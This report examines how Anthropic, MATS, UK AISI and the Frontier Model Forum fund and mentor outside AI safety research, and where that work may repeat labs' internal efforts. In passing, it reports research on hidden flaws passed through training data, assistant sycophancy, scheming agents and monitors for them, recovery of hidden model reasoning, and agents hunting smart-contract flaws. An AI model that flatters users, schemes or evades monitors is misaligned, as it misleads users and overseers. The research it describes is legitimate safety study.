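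The finding matters to developers because they often train new models on text from older ones, and a dataset that looks clean may not be safe if the older model had a hidden flaw. They can reduce the risk by using text from a model with a different base model than the new one. Anthropic published the result on its blog in July 2025, about four months after the cohort began, rather than keeping it as a commercial advantage, so rival labs and university groups could act on it at once.

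It is harder to tell how much the project drew on Anthropic's internal knowledge, because the company credits the fellows and mentors in its announcements without explaining who thought of the experiment. The idea could have come from Marks, who is interested in problems that are invisible in a model's behaviour. It could equally have come from Evans, who had found with his colleagues earlier in 2025 that training a model to write insecure code could make it misbehave on unrelated questions. Anthropic's staff might also have noticed something odd in their own training runs. If they had, the project would be a case of internal work reaching the public through fellows, rather than new research that Anthropic paid for.

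Either way, Evans's role is relevant to coordination. He does not work for Anthropic, but as a mentor he discussed the project alongside someone who does. Outside mentors can share what they learn about a lab's interests with their own groups and everyone they advise, so one fellowship may inform other outsiders besides the fellow.

### What became of the fellows

Anthropic has published several sets of results that are easy to confuse because they cover different groups. A surviving copy of an older announcement gives figures for the first cohort alone. Anthropic's January 2026 posting gave the same percentages for "previous cohorts", and by the autumn Anthropic was reporting on everyone since early 2025.

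| People counted | Research output | Jobs at Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| First cohort | Over 80% produced papers | Over 40% joined full-time |
| "Previous cohorts", as of January 2026 | Over 80% produced papers | Over 40% received a full-time offer |
| More than 200 fellows since early 2025 | Over 65% published work | Over 35% of those in past cohorts joined full-time |

If the first cohort was the size Anthropic had planned, "over 80%" means that at least 9 of 10 fellows, or 13 of 15, published. The latest figure means that at least 130 did. The share who publish has fallen while the number has grown perhaps tenfold, and the number matters more to other researchers. The share may have fallen partly because the total seems to include recent fellows who have not had time to finish. Anthropic does not give separate figures for each cohort, so readers cannot tell whether fellows who started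 in 2026 are less productive than those who started in 2025.

The measures are also slightly different. "Published work" can include software, and a fellow can produce a paper without publishing it. Some people turn down job offers, so the number of offers can differ from the number of hires. Anthropic has said elsewhere that 25 to 50% of previous fellows received offers, a range so wide that some cohorts must have done much better than others.

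As many as 70 fellows had published nothing when Anthropic compiled the latest figures. Some were still working and others may have moved on to a second project, but some of their experiments must have failed. Anthropic could post a short note about each abandoned project on its blog so that other teams do not repeat it.

Fellows whom Anthropic hires know what it is like to work without seeing its internal research, which should make them better mentors. But hiring them shrinks the group of outsiders whom the program could inform. The prospect of a job may also affect fellows' independence.

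### New tracks in 2026

USC Viterbi's *Apply Today Anthropic Fellows Program* (2026), a notice from the University of Southern California's engineering school, lists the five tracks the program had by September 2026. The first two, AI safety and AI security, cover the kind of work described so far. The third, machine learning systems and performance, is largely about making models train and run faster. The fourth is reinforcement learning, and the fifth places fellows in economics and policy at the Anthropic Institute.

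Research in the security track can help attackers as well as defenders. Two fellows, Winnie Xiao and Cole Killian, worked with Carlini and another mentor, Alwin Peng, on AI agents that look for flaws in smart contracts, which are programs that hold and move money on a blockchain. Anthropic reports that the agents identified vulnerabilities worth $4.6 million and discovered two previously unknown ones. The project warned defenders, but it also showed attackers that exploiting such flaws could be profitable.

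The systems and reinforcement learning tracks are further from the program's original purpose. Faster training helps a safety team run more experiments, but it helps every other team at the company just as much. Reinforcement learning can make a model more honest, or it can just make it more capable. Rivals would gain from knowing which methods Anthropic has tried in these areas, so mentors have more reason to be careful, and fellows can expect fewer frank answers about internal work than those who study, for example, how models deceive.

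Overlap with internal work is harder to define in economics and policy, since two economists can study the same labour market with different data and both learn something. Outsiders probably need Anthropic most for its data on how people use Claude, which no other organisation has.

### Two programs with closer access

In autumn 2026 Anthropic recruited for two more programs, which bring people closer to the company than the ordinary fellowship does. For one of them, it plans to bring philosophers, cognitive scientists, economists, lawyers and policy experts to San Francisco from January 12 to May 8, 2027. In the job posting, *Conceptual Reasoning Fellow*, Anthropic promises them "frontier Claude models and internal evaluation tooling" and a project suited to their background. Applicants need a finished or nearly finished PhD, or equivalent experience.

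Anthropic says the purpose is to "evaluate, improve, and apply Claude's capabilities" in each field. Fellows will design tests and reinforcement learning environments, which are sets of scored tasks that a model can practise on. An economist might write modelling problems with known solutions, and a philosopher might devise hard cases in ethics. The program has some connection to safety, because Anthropic hopes Claude can help with questions that have no single checkable answer, and it counts AI safety among them. But most of the projects would make Claude a better product whether or not they made it safer.

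The work is also less likely to become public. Tests lose much of their value once models have trained on them, and a competitor could use Anthropic's training tasks to improve its own models. In the posting, Anthropic asks fellows for "concrete results" and does not mention papers. If the tasks stay internal, university researchers building similar tests of legal or philosophical reasoning will not know how much of their work Anthropic has already done.

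The Anthropic Residency is for people who have led ambitious technical work elsewhere, such as professors, founders of technology companies and senior engineers. Anthropic took applications until November 22, 2026 for placements of six weeks, three months or six months. Residents do not need a background in machine learning, and the program includes self-study and talks to help them catch up. They will have a mentor and a computing budget, and will use frontier models to work on problems that Anthropic's researchers have outlined. *Anthropic Research Resident* (2026), Jobmeerkat's summary of the British posting, shows that they may join teams working on safety, security, systems or reinforcement learning.

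| | Fellows Program, early 2026 | Residency | Conceptual Reasoning fellowship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | Four months | Six weeks to six months | Four months |
| Pay as a yearly rate | About $200,000 | $350,000 to $500,000 | $300,000 to $500,000 |
| Choice of problem | Fellow chooses among mentors' ideas | Anthropic's researchers outline the problems | Anthropic matches a project to the fellow's background |
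| Models and tools | Mostly open models and public APIs | Frontier models | Frontier Claude models and internal evaluation tools |
| Usual place of work | Shared workspace in Berkeley or London | Anthropic's San Francisco offices | San Francisco |

"Frontier models" does not necessarily mean unreleased ones, since Anthropic sells access to some of the most capable models in the world. Anthropic clearly promises internal access only to the Conceptual Reasoning fellows, who can use its evaluation tooling. They could learn a good deal from it, because the tests a lab runs on its models show what the lab is worried about and trying to improve.

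The place of work may matter even more. Pilot fellows worked outside Anthropic's offices and visited occasionally, whereas Anthropic prefers residents to work in its San Francisco offices, where they will have lunch with the staff and may hear about projects unrelated to their own. A professor who returns to a university after six weeks there could keep a whole laboratory from repeating work Anthropic has already done. That would make the Residency an unusually efficient way to inform outsiders if residents go back to their institutions, but many may not, because Anthropic designed it for people who want to move into AI research full-time, at the company or elsewhere.

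### The missing contract terms

Anthropic does not appear to have published the contracts that determine what these people may repeat. Its announcements and job postings for the Fellows Program list pay, dates and locations, but not what fellows must keep confidential, who owns their code and ideas, or whether the company reviews papers before release. The Conceptual Reasoning fellows will sign up with an employer of record, a separate firm that handles the legal side of employment for Anthropic, and their duties to each company are not public either.

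Many fellows have published, so any publication review that exists cannot be blocking most of their work. But outsiders could not tell if Anthropic had delayed or changed a paper, and they would not know about one it had stopped. The stated aim of a public output is also weaker than OpenAI's condition that its grantees make their results public, because it gives fellows no evident right to publish if Anthropic objects.

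Confidentiality affects coordination more directly. Suppose a mentor tells a fellow that Anthropic tried an idea last year and gave up, and the fellow meets someone at Constellation who is about to spend six months on the same idea. The fellow could warn that person, but the contract may forbid it. Anthropic could settle the question by publishing its standard terms and letting fellows tell others that an idea had failed, even when they could not give the details.

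## Lab-employed mentors in MATS

MATS is an independent nonprofit program that pairs people entering AI safety research with experienced mentors, many of whom work at frontier labs. The labs neither pay nor employ its fellows. A mentor from Anthropic or Google DeepMind may spend most of a year supervising a fellow who shares an office with people mentored by researchers at rival labs. Information about a lab's internal work could spread further through MATS than through the lab's own fellowship, so mentors have more reason to be careful about what they share.

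### Size, terms and funding

MATS began in late 2021 with a pilot for about five people. One of them was Ryan Kidd, now its co-executive director, who described the program's history in *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*, an interview on The Cognitive Revolution podcast. The summer 2026 cohort was the largest so far, with 120 fellows and 100 mentors. About 2,200 people had applied, according to *Where do MATS alumni go?*, an unsigned analysis of the program's data. MATS now runs three cohorts a year, up from two. The autumn cohort finished on December 4, 2026, and the next one starts on January 19, 2027.

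The main program lasts 10 to 12 weeks. For winter 2027, MATS is offering a stipend of $6,400 a month, up to $16,000 a month for computing on technical projects, and housing, meals and travel. The stipend is less than half of what Anthropic pays its own fellows. After the main program, fellows can apply for an extension of 6 to 12 months at $7,680 a month, and more than 80% of those who apply get one. MATS estimates that extensions account for about 60% of the time fellows spend in the program. So if a mentor learns in the fourth month that a colleague has done similar work, most fellows are still there and can use what the mentor learned.

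According to MATS's *Financial Transparency*, the program received about $20.9 million in cash in 2025, roughly 96% of it from two closely linked philanthropic funders, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) and the Good Ventures Foundation. The three big labs appear only as donors of credits and product access, worth an estimated $120,000 from OpenAI, $100,000 from Google and $35,000 from Anthropic since late 2024. The labs contribute mainly their employees' time, so any of them could weaken MATS by telling staff to stop mentoring, but none could close it by withdrawing its donations.

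### How many mentors work at labs

MATS gives the employers of individual mentors but does not appear to publish a total for those who work at AI labs. MATS's *Neel Nanda stream applications due August 29*, a notice from July 2025, names 46 mentors for the following winter without listing their employers. According to MATS's profiles and Kidd's interview, at least 11 of them, about a quarter, worked at Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI. The real share was higher, since other mentors on the list also had lab jobs, such as Alex Turner of Google DeepMind. The list also includes Alex Cloud, who had started an Anthropic fellowship four months earlier and worked on subliminal learning during it.

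The share may have fallen since then, because in autumn 2026 MATS added tracks for biosecurity and for people founding new organisations, and many of the mentors for these tracks come from universities, funders and startups. Lab employees are probably now a minority of all mentors. But they are concentrated in experimental work on language models, where outsiders are most likely to repeat work a lab has already done.

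MATS chooses its mentors by surveying a committee of 20 to 40 researchers and leaders of organisations. The committee sees what many mentors want to work on before any fellow has applied, and could mark down an agenda that repeats another. Kidd described the committee as judging research quality and did not mention overlap.

### The Anthropic stream

MATS groups its projects into streams, each led by one or more mentors. Eleven Anthropic researchers jointly lead a stream for winter 2027. MATS's *Anthropic* lists the stream's research areas, among them scalable oversight, resistance to attack, and "model organisms", which are models that researchers deliberately give a flaw to study it. These areas are about as broad as the ones in OpenAI's calls, but the mentors' descriptions of their own work are more revealing. Jack Lindsey writes that his team monitors the neural activity of Anthropic's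 production models for signs of deception, and Trenton Bricken writes that he is working on getting Claude to detect misalignment automatically. Anyone planning to build an automated auditor can therefore learn, without applying, that Anthropic is already working on one.

Applicants submit a single application for all 11 mentors. Those who get in then choose a project as follows:

1. At the start of the program, Anthropic runs a pitch session in which mentors present ideas. Fellows can pitch their own as well.
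2. Fellows have about a week to try out the ideas that interest them.
3. They submit their preferences.
4. In the second week, they receive a project, and whoever pitched it becomes the primary mentor. Other mentors can join as co-mentors.

Fellows learn more from the pitch session than they could from one mentor. Each pitch is a positive signal, and fellows hear about projects they will not end up doing. A fellow with their own idea can put it to several people who know different parts of Anthropic's internal work, rather than the one or two in an ordinary supervision meeting, so there is a fair chance that one of them will recognise something a colleague has tried.

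A mentor may correctly judge that an idea is new but wrongly expect it to work. The trial week may let a fellow discover this in a few days instead of several months. However, MATS does not mention any written record of the trials. Others in the stream may hear why a fellow dropped an idea, but a student elsewhere could easily start on the same one.

After the trial week, fellows meet their mentors weekly. According to MATS's *Autumn 2026*, the primary mentor is the main decision-maker on a project's key milestones. This mentor also proposed the project, which helps because they presumably had reasons to think nobody at Anthropic had already done it.

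OpenAI staff used to take part in the same session. MATS's *Anthropic and OpenAI Megastream* lists 11 mentors from Anthropic and two from OpenAI, and describes pitches from "dozens of researchers" at those companies, the nonprofit Redwood Research and other organisations. In May 2026 MATS showed this joint stream alongside the newer Anthropic-only one, whose description does not mention pitches from elsewhere. OpenAI still supplies mentors to MATS, but if the joint session has ended, researchers from the two rival labs have lost a useful opportunity to hear each other's ideas in front of fellows who worked for neither.

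### The Google DeepMind stream

Google DeepMind's stream publishes a more detailed list of ideas. Its listed mentor is Victoria Krakovna, who studies deceptive behaviour in AI systems, and its fellows work in London. The stream focuses on AI systems that might scheme, which means secretly pursuing their own aims. MATS's *Google DeepMind* sets out 22 illustrative directions, 10 on measuring this risk and 12 on reducing it. Most describe a particular kind of test or safeguard, so readers get a good idea of what the team considers worth doing.

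The list doesn't show which of the 22 example projects are still open, though. The mentors say they have already supervised many of them, and that the real projects will be similar but not identical. An outsider who picks an example could repeat a previous fellow's project, and would find out only if that fellow had published. The mentors could fix this in a few minutes by linking each finished example to its paper, or adding a note where a project failed.

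Near the start of the program, admitted fellows get a list of concrete projects, each of which already has a primary mentor. They have time to read the relevant literature, question the mentors and talk to one another before they rank their choices and say whom they would like to work with. The stream then forms teams, usually of two or three, to satisfy as many preferences as it can.

Both streams let fellows question mentors before they commit, but at different points. In the DeepMind stream, a fellow can check a written list against published papers before running any experiments. The Anthropic fellow has already started and has less time to read, but learns how an idea performs in practice. A written list is also easier for colleagues to check, since only the people in the room hear a pitch. If Krakovna's team circulates its list inside Google DeepMind before fellows see it, someone on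 another team can point out an overlap.

The timing matters more for everyone else than for the fellows, who have already committed to the program. If the stream published its project list when the cohort started, other researchers could avoid those projects for the next three months. At present they can see only the illustrative directions.

### Neel Nanda's exploration phase

Neel Nanda, who leads the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind, runs a stream on his own and has worked with about 60 MATS fellows. Most MATS streams admit only people who will do the full program, but Nanda first takes a much larger group for a trial. For summer 2026, DMANET's *Neel Nanda's MATS Summer 2026 Applications Open!* (2025) announced a five-week online exploration phase in February and March for about 32 candidates, some of whom would continue. In the previous round, about eight of the 32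 went on to work with him.

Nanda gives outsiders unusually clear guidance before any of this. He publishes a long list of problems he would like people to work on. According to his MATS profile, *Neel Nanda*, he has also become more pessimistic since mid-2024 about ambitious interpretability, the attempt to understand a model's workings completely. He now does less basic science and prefers simpler methods that solve practical safety problems. This is one of the few public negative signals from a lab researcher. People who disagree with his judgement of the whole approach can keep pursuing it, but they at least know that the head of a large team has shifted his effort elsewhere.

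Applicants spend around ten hours on a small research project and send Nanda the results. Those accepted into the exploration phase attend talks, try short projects together and finish with a two-week research sprint in pairs. About two dozen people then leave without taking up one of Nanda's places, but with a good idea of what a Google DeepMind team leader finds promising. They can use this in their later work, and most programs give rejected applicants nothing comparable.

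| Stream | What anyone can learn | What applicants can learn | What admitted fellows learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Broad areas and mentors' current interests | Little more, unless a mentor volunteers it in an interview | Mentors' project ideas, at the start of the program |
| Google DeepMind | 22 illustrative directions | Little more, unless a mentor volunteers it in an interview | A written project list, shortly before the program |
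| Neel Nanda | Problems he recommends and an approach he doubts | For about 32 candidates, five weeks of talks and trial research | Regular advice from Nanda while they write a paper |

Mentors also get information from applicants during selection. According to MATS, some streams ask applicants for a longer research proposal, and mentors read the applications and rank the people they want. A lab-employed mentor can therefore see what outsiders plan to do, but MATS does not promise applicants feedback on their proposals.

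### The mentor's two obligations

A lab-employed mentor has agreed to keep the company's internal work confidential, and the company may review papers that carry the mentor's name. But a fellow who has signed nothing with the lab can repeat what the mentor says to anyone in the MATS office, including people whose mentors work for a competitor. Kidd stressed that MATS does not employ its fellows, who live on grants from a third party, and he thinks this arrangement is part of the appeal.

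This is more awkward for the mentor than a fellowship run by the lab. Anthropic can set confidentiality terms for its own fellows, so a mentor there might feel able to explain why an idea failed. With a MATS fellow, the same mentor has to assume the explanation could reach OpenAI or Google DeepMind within days. The safest course is to discuss published work, give opinions without reasons, and leave sensitive topics out of the pitch session.

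Labs could reduce the risk by asking fellows to sign non-disclosure agreements, as OpenAI has done with visitors to its office for talks or events. A fellow who signed would probably hear more but could pass on less, so the agreement would help one project but make MATS a less useful source of information for everyone else.

MATS does not seem to have published rules on what a lab-employed mentor may disclose, or on whether a fellow can publish if the mentor's employer objects. It lists a conflict-of-interest policy and a whistleblower policy among its governing documents, and tells applicants how often mentors hold meetings and how quickly they answer messages, but its stream descriptions do not address either question. No mentor or fellow appears to have described publicly how they handle these issues.

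The closest thing to testimony comes from Dan Valentine, a former fellow who now works at Anthropic. In MATS's *Advance your career in AI alignment & security*, he recalls that his mentor, Ethan Perez, helped by "getting access to more models or to lots of compute budget". Perez leads a team at Anthropic, so this may have meant internal access to unreleased models, but it could also have meant a higher usage limit on public ones. The remark shows that a well-connected mentor can get a fellow resources as well as advice, but not whether those resources came with conditions.

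Asymmetric Security, which responds to cyberattacks and is not a frontier lab, tells applicants to its stream more explicitly that it holds non-public data from real incidents and wants fellows to help build tests from it. Applicants can therefore decide beforehand whether they want to work with confidential material. The Anthropic and Google DeepMind stream descriptions include no similar offer, so applicants to those streams should probably expect to use public tools.

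In practice, fellows' dependence on their mentors limits their freedom to publish. If a lab held back a joint paper, a fellow could in principle write up their own part of the project alone. But decisions about extensions rest partly on the mentor's endorsement, and a fellow looking for a job will want a good reference, so few would publish against a mentor's wishes even if they had the legal right to.

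Some joint work by MATS fellows and lab staff has been published even though it reflected badly on the lab's own product. One example that MATS features is *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), which Meg Tong worked on as a fellow and whose 19 authors included Perez and other Anthropic staff. The paper found that five leading AI assistants, including Anthropic's, tended to tell users what they wanted to hear. It traced this partly to the human ratings used in training, since people sometimes preferred a convincing answer that agreed with them to a correct one.

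More recently, in August 2026, the fellows Alexander Panfilov and Joachim Schaeffer and their colleagues published a security flaw that let them recover reasoning that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google meant to hide from users. They disclosed it responsibly and proposed fixes. MATS does not say who mentored the project, so it is weaker evidence about lab-employed mentors than the sycophancy paper. But it shows that MATS fellows can publish work that embarrasses all three companies.

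### Mentors who change labs

Mentors sometimes move between labs while they are active in MATS. Arthur Conmy, himself a former MATS fellow, has worked at Redwood Research and Google DeepMind. The Cognitive Revolution introduced him as a DeepMind researcher in early 2026, but the MATS page *Arthur Conmy* now lists his employer as Anthropic. He mentors from London and chooses projects by discussing ideas with each fellow. Among the mentors in the Anthropic stream, Nicholas Carlini came from Google DeepMind and Stephen McAleer from OpenAI.

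Contracts that are not public determine what mentors can take with them when they leave a lab. People who change jobs can generally use their skills, experience and published work. They normally have to leave unpublished results, code and data behind, and usually must keep confidential information secret after the job ends. As in the Anthropic Fellows Program, mentors' sense of which ideas are dead ends still influences the projects they choose, but they can't tell a fellow where it came from.

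That knowledge also goes out of date. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, reported in November 2026 that the length of the software tasks that models can complete was doubling about every 3.6 months. A method that failed on the models of early 2025 might work on today's, and a mentor who left a lab then could not know whether former colleagues had retried it.

A mentor's change of employer in the middle of a project also causes practical problems. With an extension, a fellow can work with one mentor for more than a year, long enough for this to happen. A paper started while the mentor was at one lab and finished at another might have to satisfy both companies. The fellow could also lose any models or computing the first lab had supplied.

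Fellows and candidates can carry information between labs more freely than mentors can. Conmy interviews people from Nanda's exploration phase whom Nanda does not have room for. A candidate could spend five weeks learning what interests a team leader at Google DeepMind and then start a project with a mentor at Anthropic. Unless candidates have signed an agreement not to, they can tell the new mentor everything they heard. None of it is likely to be secret, since Nanda knows he is talking to 32 outsiders, but it could still keep a fellow at one lab from repeating a project that the other lab is supervising.

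### What MATS's figures measure

By MATS's latest count, 631 researchers have taken part since late 2021 and have helped produce more than 220 papers with over 19,000 citations. That is about one paper for every three participants, but most papers have several authors and recent fellows have had little time to publish. Citations have more than doubled since January 2026, when MATS reported more than 160 papers and 7,800 citations.

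These totals show that MATS is productive, but not whether it prevents duplicated effort. A paper that accidentally repeats a lab's internal work adds as much to the totals as an original one. It may even attract more citations, because labs tend to work on questions many other people care about.

The career figures have the same limitation. MATS reports that 75% of alumni from before 2026 work in AI alignment, transparency or security, and that about 10% have co-founded an organisation. An alumnus who joins a lab no longer risks duplicating its internal work, but can't warn people outside the lab who might duplicate it.

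MATS also surveyed its alumni in 2025 and got 123 replies. *Where do MATS alumni go?* reports that 32 respondents credited the program with better research or technical skills, 30 with a stronger résumé, 24 with professional connections and 21 with a reference from their mentor. Learning what labs were already working on was not among the listed answers, although some of it may come under connections. According to the analysis, successful alumni were more likely to reply. Its employment figures are also hard to believe, because they show all 18 respondents from the most recent cohort working at frontier labs but 94% of them working at AI safety organisations.

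In its evaluation of the winter 2023–24 program, MATS asked fellows what they would have done otherwise, and 24% said they might have done independent alignment research without a mentor. People in that position are especially likely to repeat a lab's internal work, because nobody who knows about that work reviews their plans. Even a cautious mentor who only ever says "I'd pick something else" would help them. Another 21% said they might have taken a job at a technology company outside alignment, in which case they would not have been doing safety research that could duplicate a lab's.

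There is one hint that MATS has helped separate groups knowingly work on the same idea. It lists inoculation prompting, the subject of separate papers from Anthropic and UK AISI, among the research directions its fellows helped develop. A shared connection to MATS fellows would be a better explanation than coincidence for the two groups using the same name, though MATS does not say which fellows were involved or when the groups first spoke.

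The program's record of failed projects would be much more useful to outsiders than its citation count. Nathan Labenz, who hosted the interview with Kidd, said he would love to search an archive of everything MATS fellows had tried. Kidd replied that the public database covers only published papers, that some other work appears in blog posts, and that "many more research artifacts have been produced than are visible there."

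## Lab money awarded by outside bodies: the Alignment Project and the AI Safety Fund

Labs can also pay for outside research through a fund run by another organisation, which calls for proposals and decides which ones to support. This makes it harder for a lab to favour research it expects to like, but the organisation may know nothing about the lab's internal work and could approve a project that repeats it. The two main examples are the Alignment Project, run by the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), and the AI Safety Fund, which four AI companies and several philanthropic funders set up in 2023.

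### Who pays for the Alignment Project

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) launched the Alignment Project in July 2025 with about £15 million. The first backers included Anthropic, Amazon Web Services, British and Canadian public research bodies, and philanthropic funders. OpenAI, Microsoft and others joined in February 2026 and brought the total to £27 million, according to AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. OpenAI gave $7.5 million (about £5.6 million), a fifth of the fund and nearly half of the money added in February. Anthropic and Microsoft do not appear to have disclosed how much they contributed.

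The technology news site DIGIT called the Alignment Project's £27 million a "rounding error" beside the trillions going into AI development, and questioned how seriously the companies take the project. For outside researchers, though, it is a lot of money, more than three times what OpenAI offered in its Superalignment Fast Grants.

The Alignment Project received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. UK AISI shortlisted 101 and funded 60, in eight countries according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*. About one applicant in 13 succeeded, compared with one in 54 for the Superalignment grants. If the awards used up the whole fund, they averaged £450,000. Six in ten shortlisted proposals won money, so most of the selection happened at the first stage, when reviewers saw only a short form.

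### How reviewers choose, and whom they help

UK AISI explained the process to applicants in the UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* and answered their questions in the UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025). It works as follows:

1. Applicants submit an expression of interest, with up to 500 words on the problem, their solution and what is new about it.
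2. Research Sponsors, who are experts at UK AISI, judge whether the project is relevant, feasible, innovative and of practical use, and whether the team can deliver it.
3. Each shortlisted applicant works with a Research Sponsor for about four weeks to improve the proposal's scope, methods and budget.
4. A separate panel assesses the full proposals. The sponsors do not sit on it, because they might argue for the people they have helped.
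5. Any funder in the coalition may also review and score applications by its own criteria.
6. A selection board makes the final decisions.

UK AISI scheduled only a week between the application deadline and the shortlist, though reviewers could start on early applications before the deadline. Reviewers judging innovation can compare a proposal with published research but not with a lab's unpublished work, so a project that repeats unpublished work will look as original as one that doesn't.

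The four weeks with a sponsor are the best time to change a redundant project, because the applicant has not yet committed to a plan or budget. About 700 applicants missed the shortlist and received no individual feedback. Any whose project overlapped with a lab's work may have found other funding and done it.

### OpenAI's assurance and the other funders

OpenAI said that its money would not "influence the existing process" and would only let the fund support more projects that had already passed review. This is believable because the original timetable put the shortlist in September 2025 and the funding decisions in November, before OpenAI's grant became public in February 2026. OpenAI may have discussed the grant with UK AISI for some time before that, but there is no sign that it helped choose projects.

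The assurance applies only to OpenAI and to that round. Anthropic and AWS were in the coalition from the start, when UK AISI told applicants that each funder could score their proposals. Applicants also had to let UK AISI "and partners" process the information in their forms. Anthropic's staff could therefore have read and scored proposals, though neither Anthropic nor UK AISI appears to have said whether they did.

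Members of the coalition can also pay for particular projects. Amii (2026), a Canadian AI institute, reported that two of its researchers' projects were funded through a program run by CIFAR, a Canadian research organisation in the coalition. If Anthropic assigned its contribution in the same way, it may have used its own scores to choose which projects it paid for.

### What labs contribute besides money

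Computing is the main non-cash contribution. DIGIT reported at the launch that recipients could share up to £5 million in cloud computing credits, and Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* named AWS and Anthropic as suppliers of computing. The project also offers API credits. This support lets grantees run bigger experiments, but the published terms don't offer them internal access.

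Two of the seven expert advisers have ties to labs. Sydney Levine is a research scientist at Google DeepMind, and Zico Kolter sits on OpenAI's board, according to Transformer. The British government's press release mentions Kolter's post at Carnegie Mellon University but not his OpenAI role. The UK AI Security Institute says the advisers "guide the direction and research focus" of the project, but does not mention them reading individual proposals. They might steer the project away from a topic that labs have covered well, but they are unlikely to catch an individual redundant experiment.

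During a project, the grantee typically has a monthly call with a Research Sponsor. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project*, the institute has hired senior people from OpenAI and Google DeepMind, so some sponsors may know what their former labs had tried by the time they left. These sponsors face the same limits as mentors who change labs.

### Topics that labs are less likely to cover

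By paying for research that labs tend to neglect, the fund can reduce duplicated effort without access to any lab's secrets. In *The Alignment Project by UK AISI*, the UK AI Security Institute explains that it deliberately chose areas it thinks the AI safety community underrates. It arranged them by discipline to attract people such as mathematicians, economists and cognitive scientists, and referred applicants to lists by Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Redwood Research for further ideas.

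OpenAI gave a similar reason for contributing. It considers labs best placed to do research that needs frontier models and a lot of computing power, but not many other kinds of research. It wants outsiders to explore theories and assumptions that may not fit any lab's plans. Researchers can take this as encouragement to do conceptual and theoretical work, though it is as broad as the encouragement in OpenAI's own calls.

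The three projects that UK AISI featured in its announcement differ in how well their topics protect against repeating the labs' internal work. The economists Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris are studying how an AI system adapts to its user's preferences over time, and how deciding what it remembers or forgets could shape its behaviour. They use methods from the economics of incentives and information that few alignment researchers know, so they are unlikely to repeat much of the labs' work.

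LawZero, a nonprofit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, is building a system called Scientist AI. One part proposes hypotheses and another checks them. They communicate in ordinary language so that people can follow the reasoning. LawZero trains the checker to have as little agency as possible, which should make it less likely to deceive or pursue a hidden agenda. LawZero's overall design is unusual, but its work probably overlaps somewhat with that of labs, which also train models to check other models' work, as OpenAI did with its AI critics.

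Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford run the greatest risk of repeating labs' internal work. They study optimisers, the procedures that adjust a model's internal values during training. Many sets of values can fit the same training data, and it is hard to predict which set today's optimisers will produce. Silverstein helped develop an alternative called Energy Conserving Descent, whose behaviour should follow a known probability distribution. If that holds at a useful scale, researchers might be able to steer training towards aligned solutions and away from simpler, misaligned ones. But every frontier lab has a commercial reason to test new optimisers and keep the results to itself, so a lab may already know that some variant fails on large models.

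### The second round

In February 2026 the British government promised that a second round would open that summer. The project's website now lists applications as closed and UK AISI as "unlikely to run a similar program in 2026". UK AISI expects to offer other academic grants and refers researchers to its *Grants* page, which describes a Challenge Fund with grants of up to £200,000 for AI security research but no new round for alignment.

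UK AISI has not published a reason. The money may have run out, since the first round awarded over £27 million, according to the website. If so, another round of that size would need new contributions from the labs and other funders. Without another round, people who revised a rejected proposal cannot resubmit it to the program, and researchers have no newer call from which to learn which topics the coalition considers important.

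### The AI Safety Fund and its change of manager

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the AI Safety Fund in October 2023 through the Frontier Model Forum, their industry body. Together with Eric Schmidt, the investor Jaan Tallinn and two charitable foundations, they committed over $10 million, according to the Forum's *Announcing Chris Meserole as Executive Director and the New AI Safety Fund*. The Forum presented the fund as part of keeping a pledge the companies had made at the White House to help outsiders find and report weaknesses in their models. The fund focused mainly on tests for dangerous capabilities and on red teaming, in which researchers attack a model to find its flaws.

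The companies had the Meridian Institute, an American nonprofit, run the fund with support from an advisory committee. The Forum planned to fill the committee with independent experts, "experts from AI companies" and experienced grant-makers. This plan gave lab staff a formal advisory role, but the Forum did not say whether they would see individual proposals.

The AI Safety Fund's first grants, in 2024, went to researchers it had approached, according to *AI Safety Fund initiates first round of research grants* from the Frontier Model Forum (FMF). By June 2025 the fund had helped pay for the Virology Capabilities Test, which the nonprofit SecureBio developed to check whether frontier models could help malicious people do dangerous virology. *Latest from the FMF* also mentions tests for bacterial threats.

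Meridian held an open competition in late 2024 with two requests for proposals, one on biological risks (AI Safety Fund, *RFP*, 2024) and one on AI agents (AI Safety Fund, *RFP*, 2024). In both, it described the fund as "independent of its funders" and promised that criticism of the funders would not rule out a grant. It also listed relevant papers, including some from OpenAI and Anthropic, and asked applicants to explain how their project related to existing research, which in practice meant published research.

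Meridian closed before the winners were announced. In May 2025 the Meridian Institute (2025) said it was closing because of a financial crisis, and the Forum, which the labs had founded, took over the fund. The AI Safety Fund had advertised its independence from the labs, but in a notice preserved in a copy of its old website, it presented the Forum's "close connection to leading frontier AI developers" as an advantage.

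The Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*, published in December 2025, lists 11 recipients of more than $5 million, chosen from over 100 proposals. Apollo Research is building monitors that try to detect scheming by AI agents without looking inside the model. SecureBio is testing whether agents can carry out tasks that would enable large-scale harm, and Morgan State University is comparing how well people do cybersecurity work with and without AI. Applications had closed in January, four months before Meridian announced its closure. The Forum did not say whether Meridian's reviewers or its own staff made the final choice.

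The Frontier Model Forum plans to spend the remaining money on "narrowly-scoped research projects that target urgent bottlenecks", according to its *AI Safety Fund*. It has not published how much remains and lists no round after the second.

| | Alignment Project | AI Safety Fund, open calls |
|---|---|---|
| Usual award | £50,000 to £1 million | Up to $600,000 for biosecurity, $500,000 for agents |
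| Recommended or permitted length | Usually 6 to 24 months | A year at most |
| Subject | Alignment and control, including pure theory | Frontier models and related tools |
| Publication | Any limits depend on the funder and project | Open by default, with exceptions for harmful or private material |

The AI Safety Fund's publication terms are better for other researchers than the Alignment Project's, since most results can be expected to become available to them. Alignment Project grantees own their intellectual property, but UK AISI advised them to check with the funder before releasing anything. A company that takes venture capital through the project may face further limits.

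### Whether anyone checks for internal work

No public document about either fund describes checking proposals against the labs' unpublished research, or a procedure for lab staff to warn reviewers about overlap. Lab staff may have seen proposals, as funders in the Alignment Project or as advisers to the AI Safety Fund.

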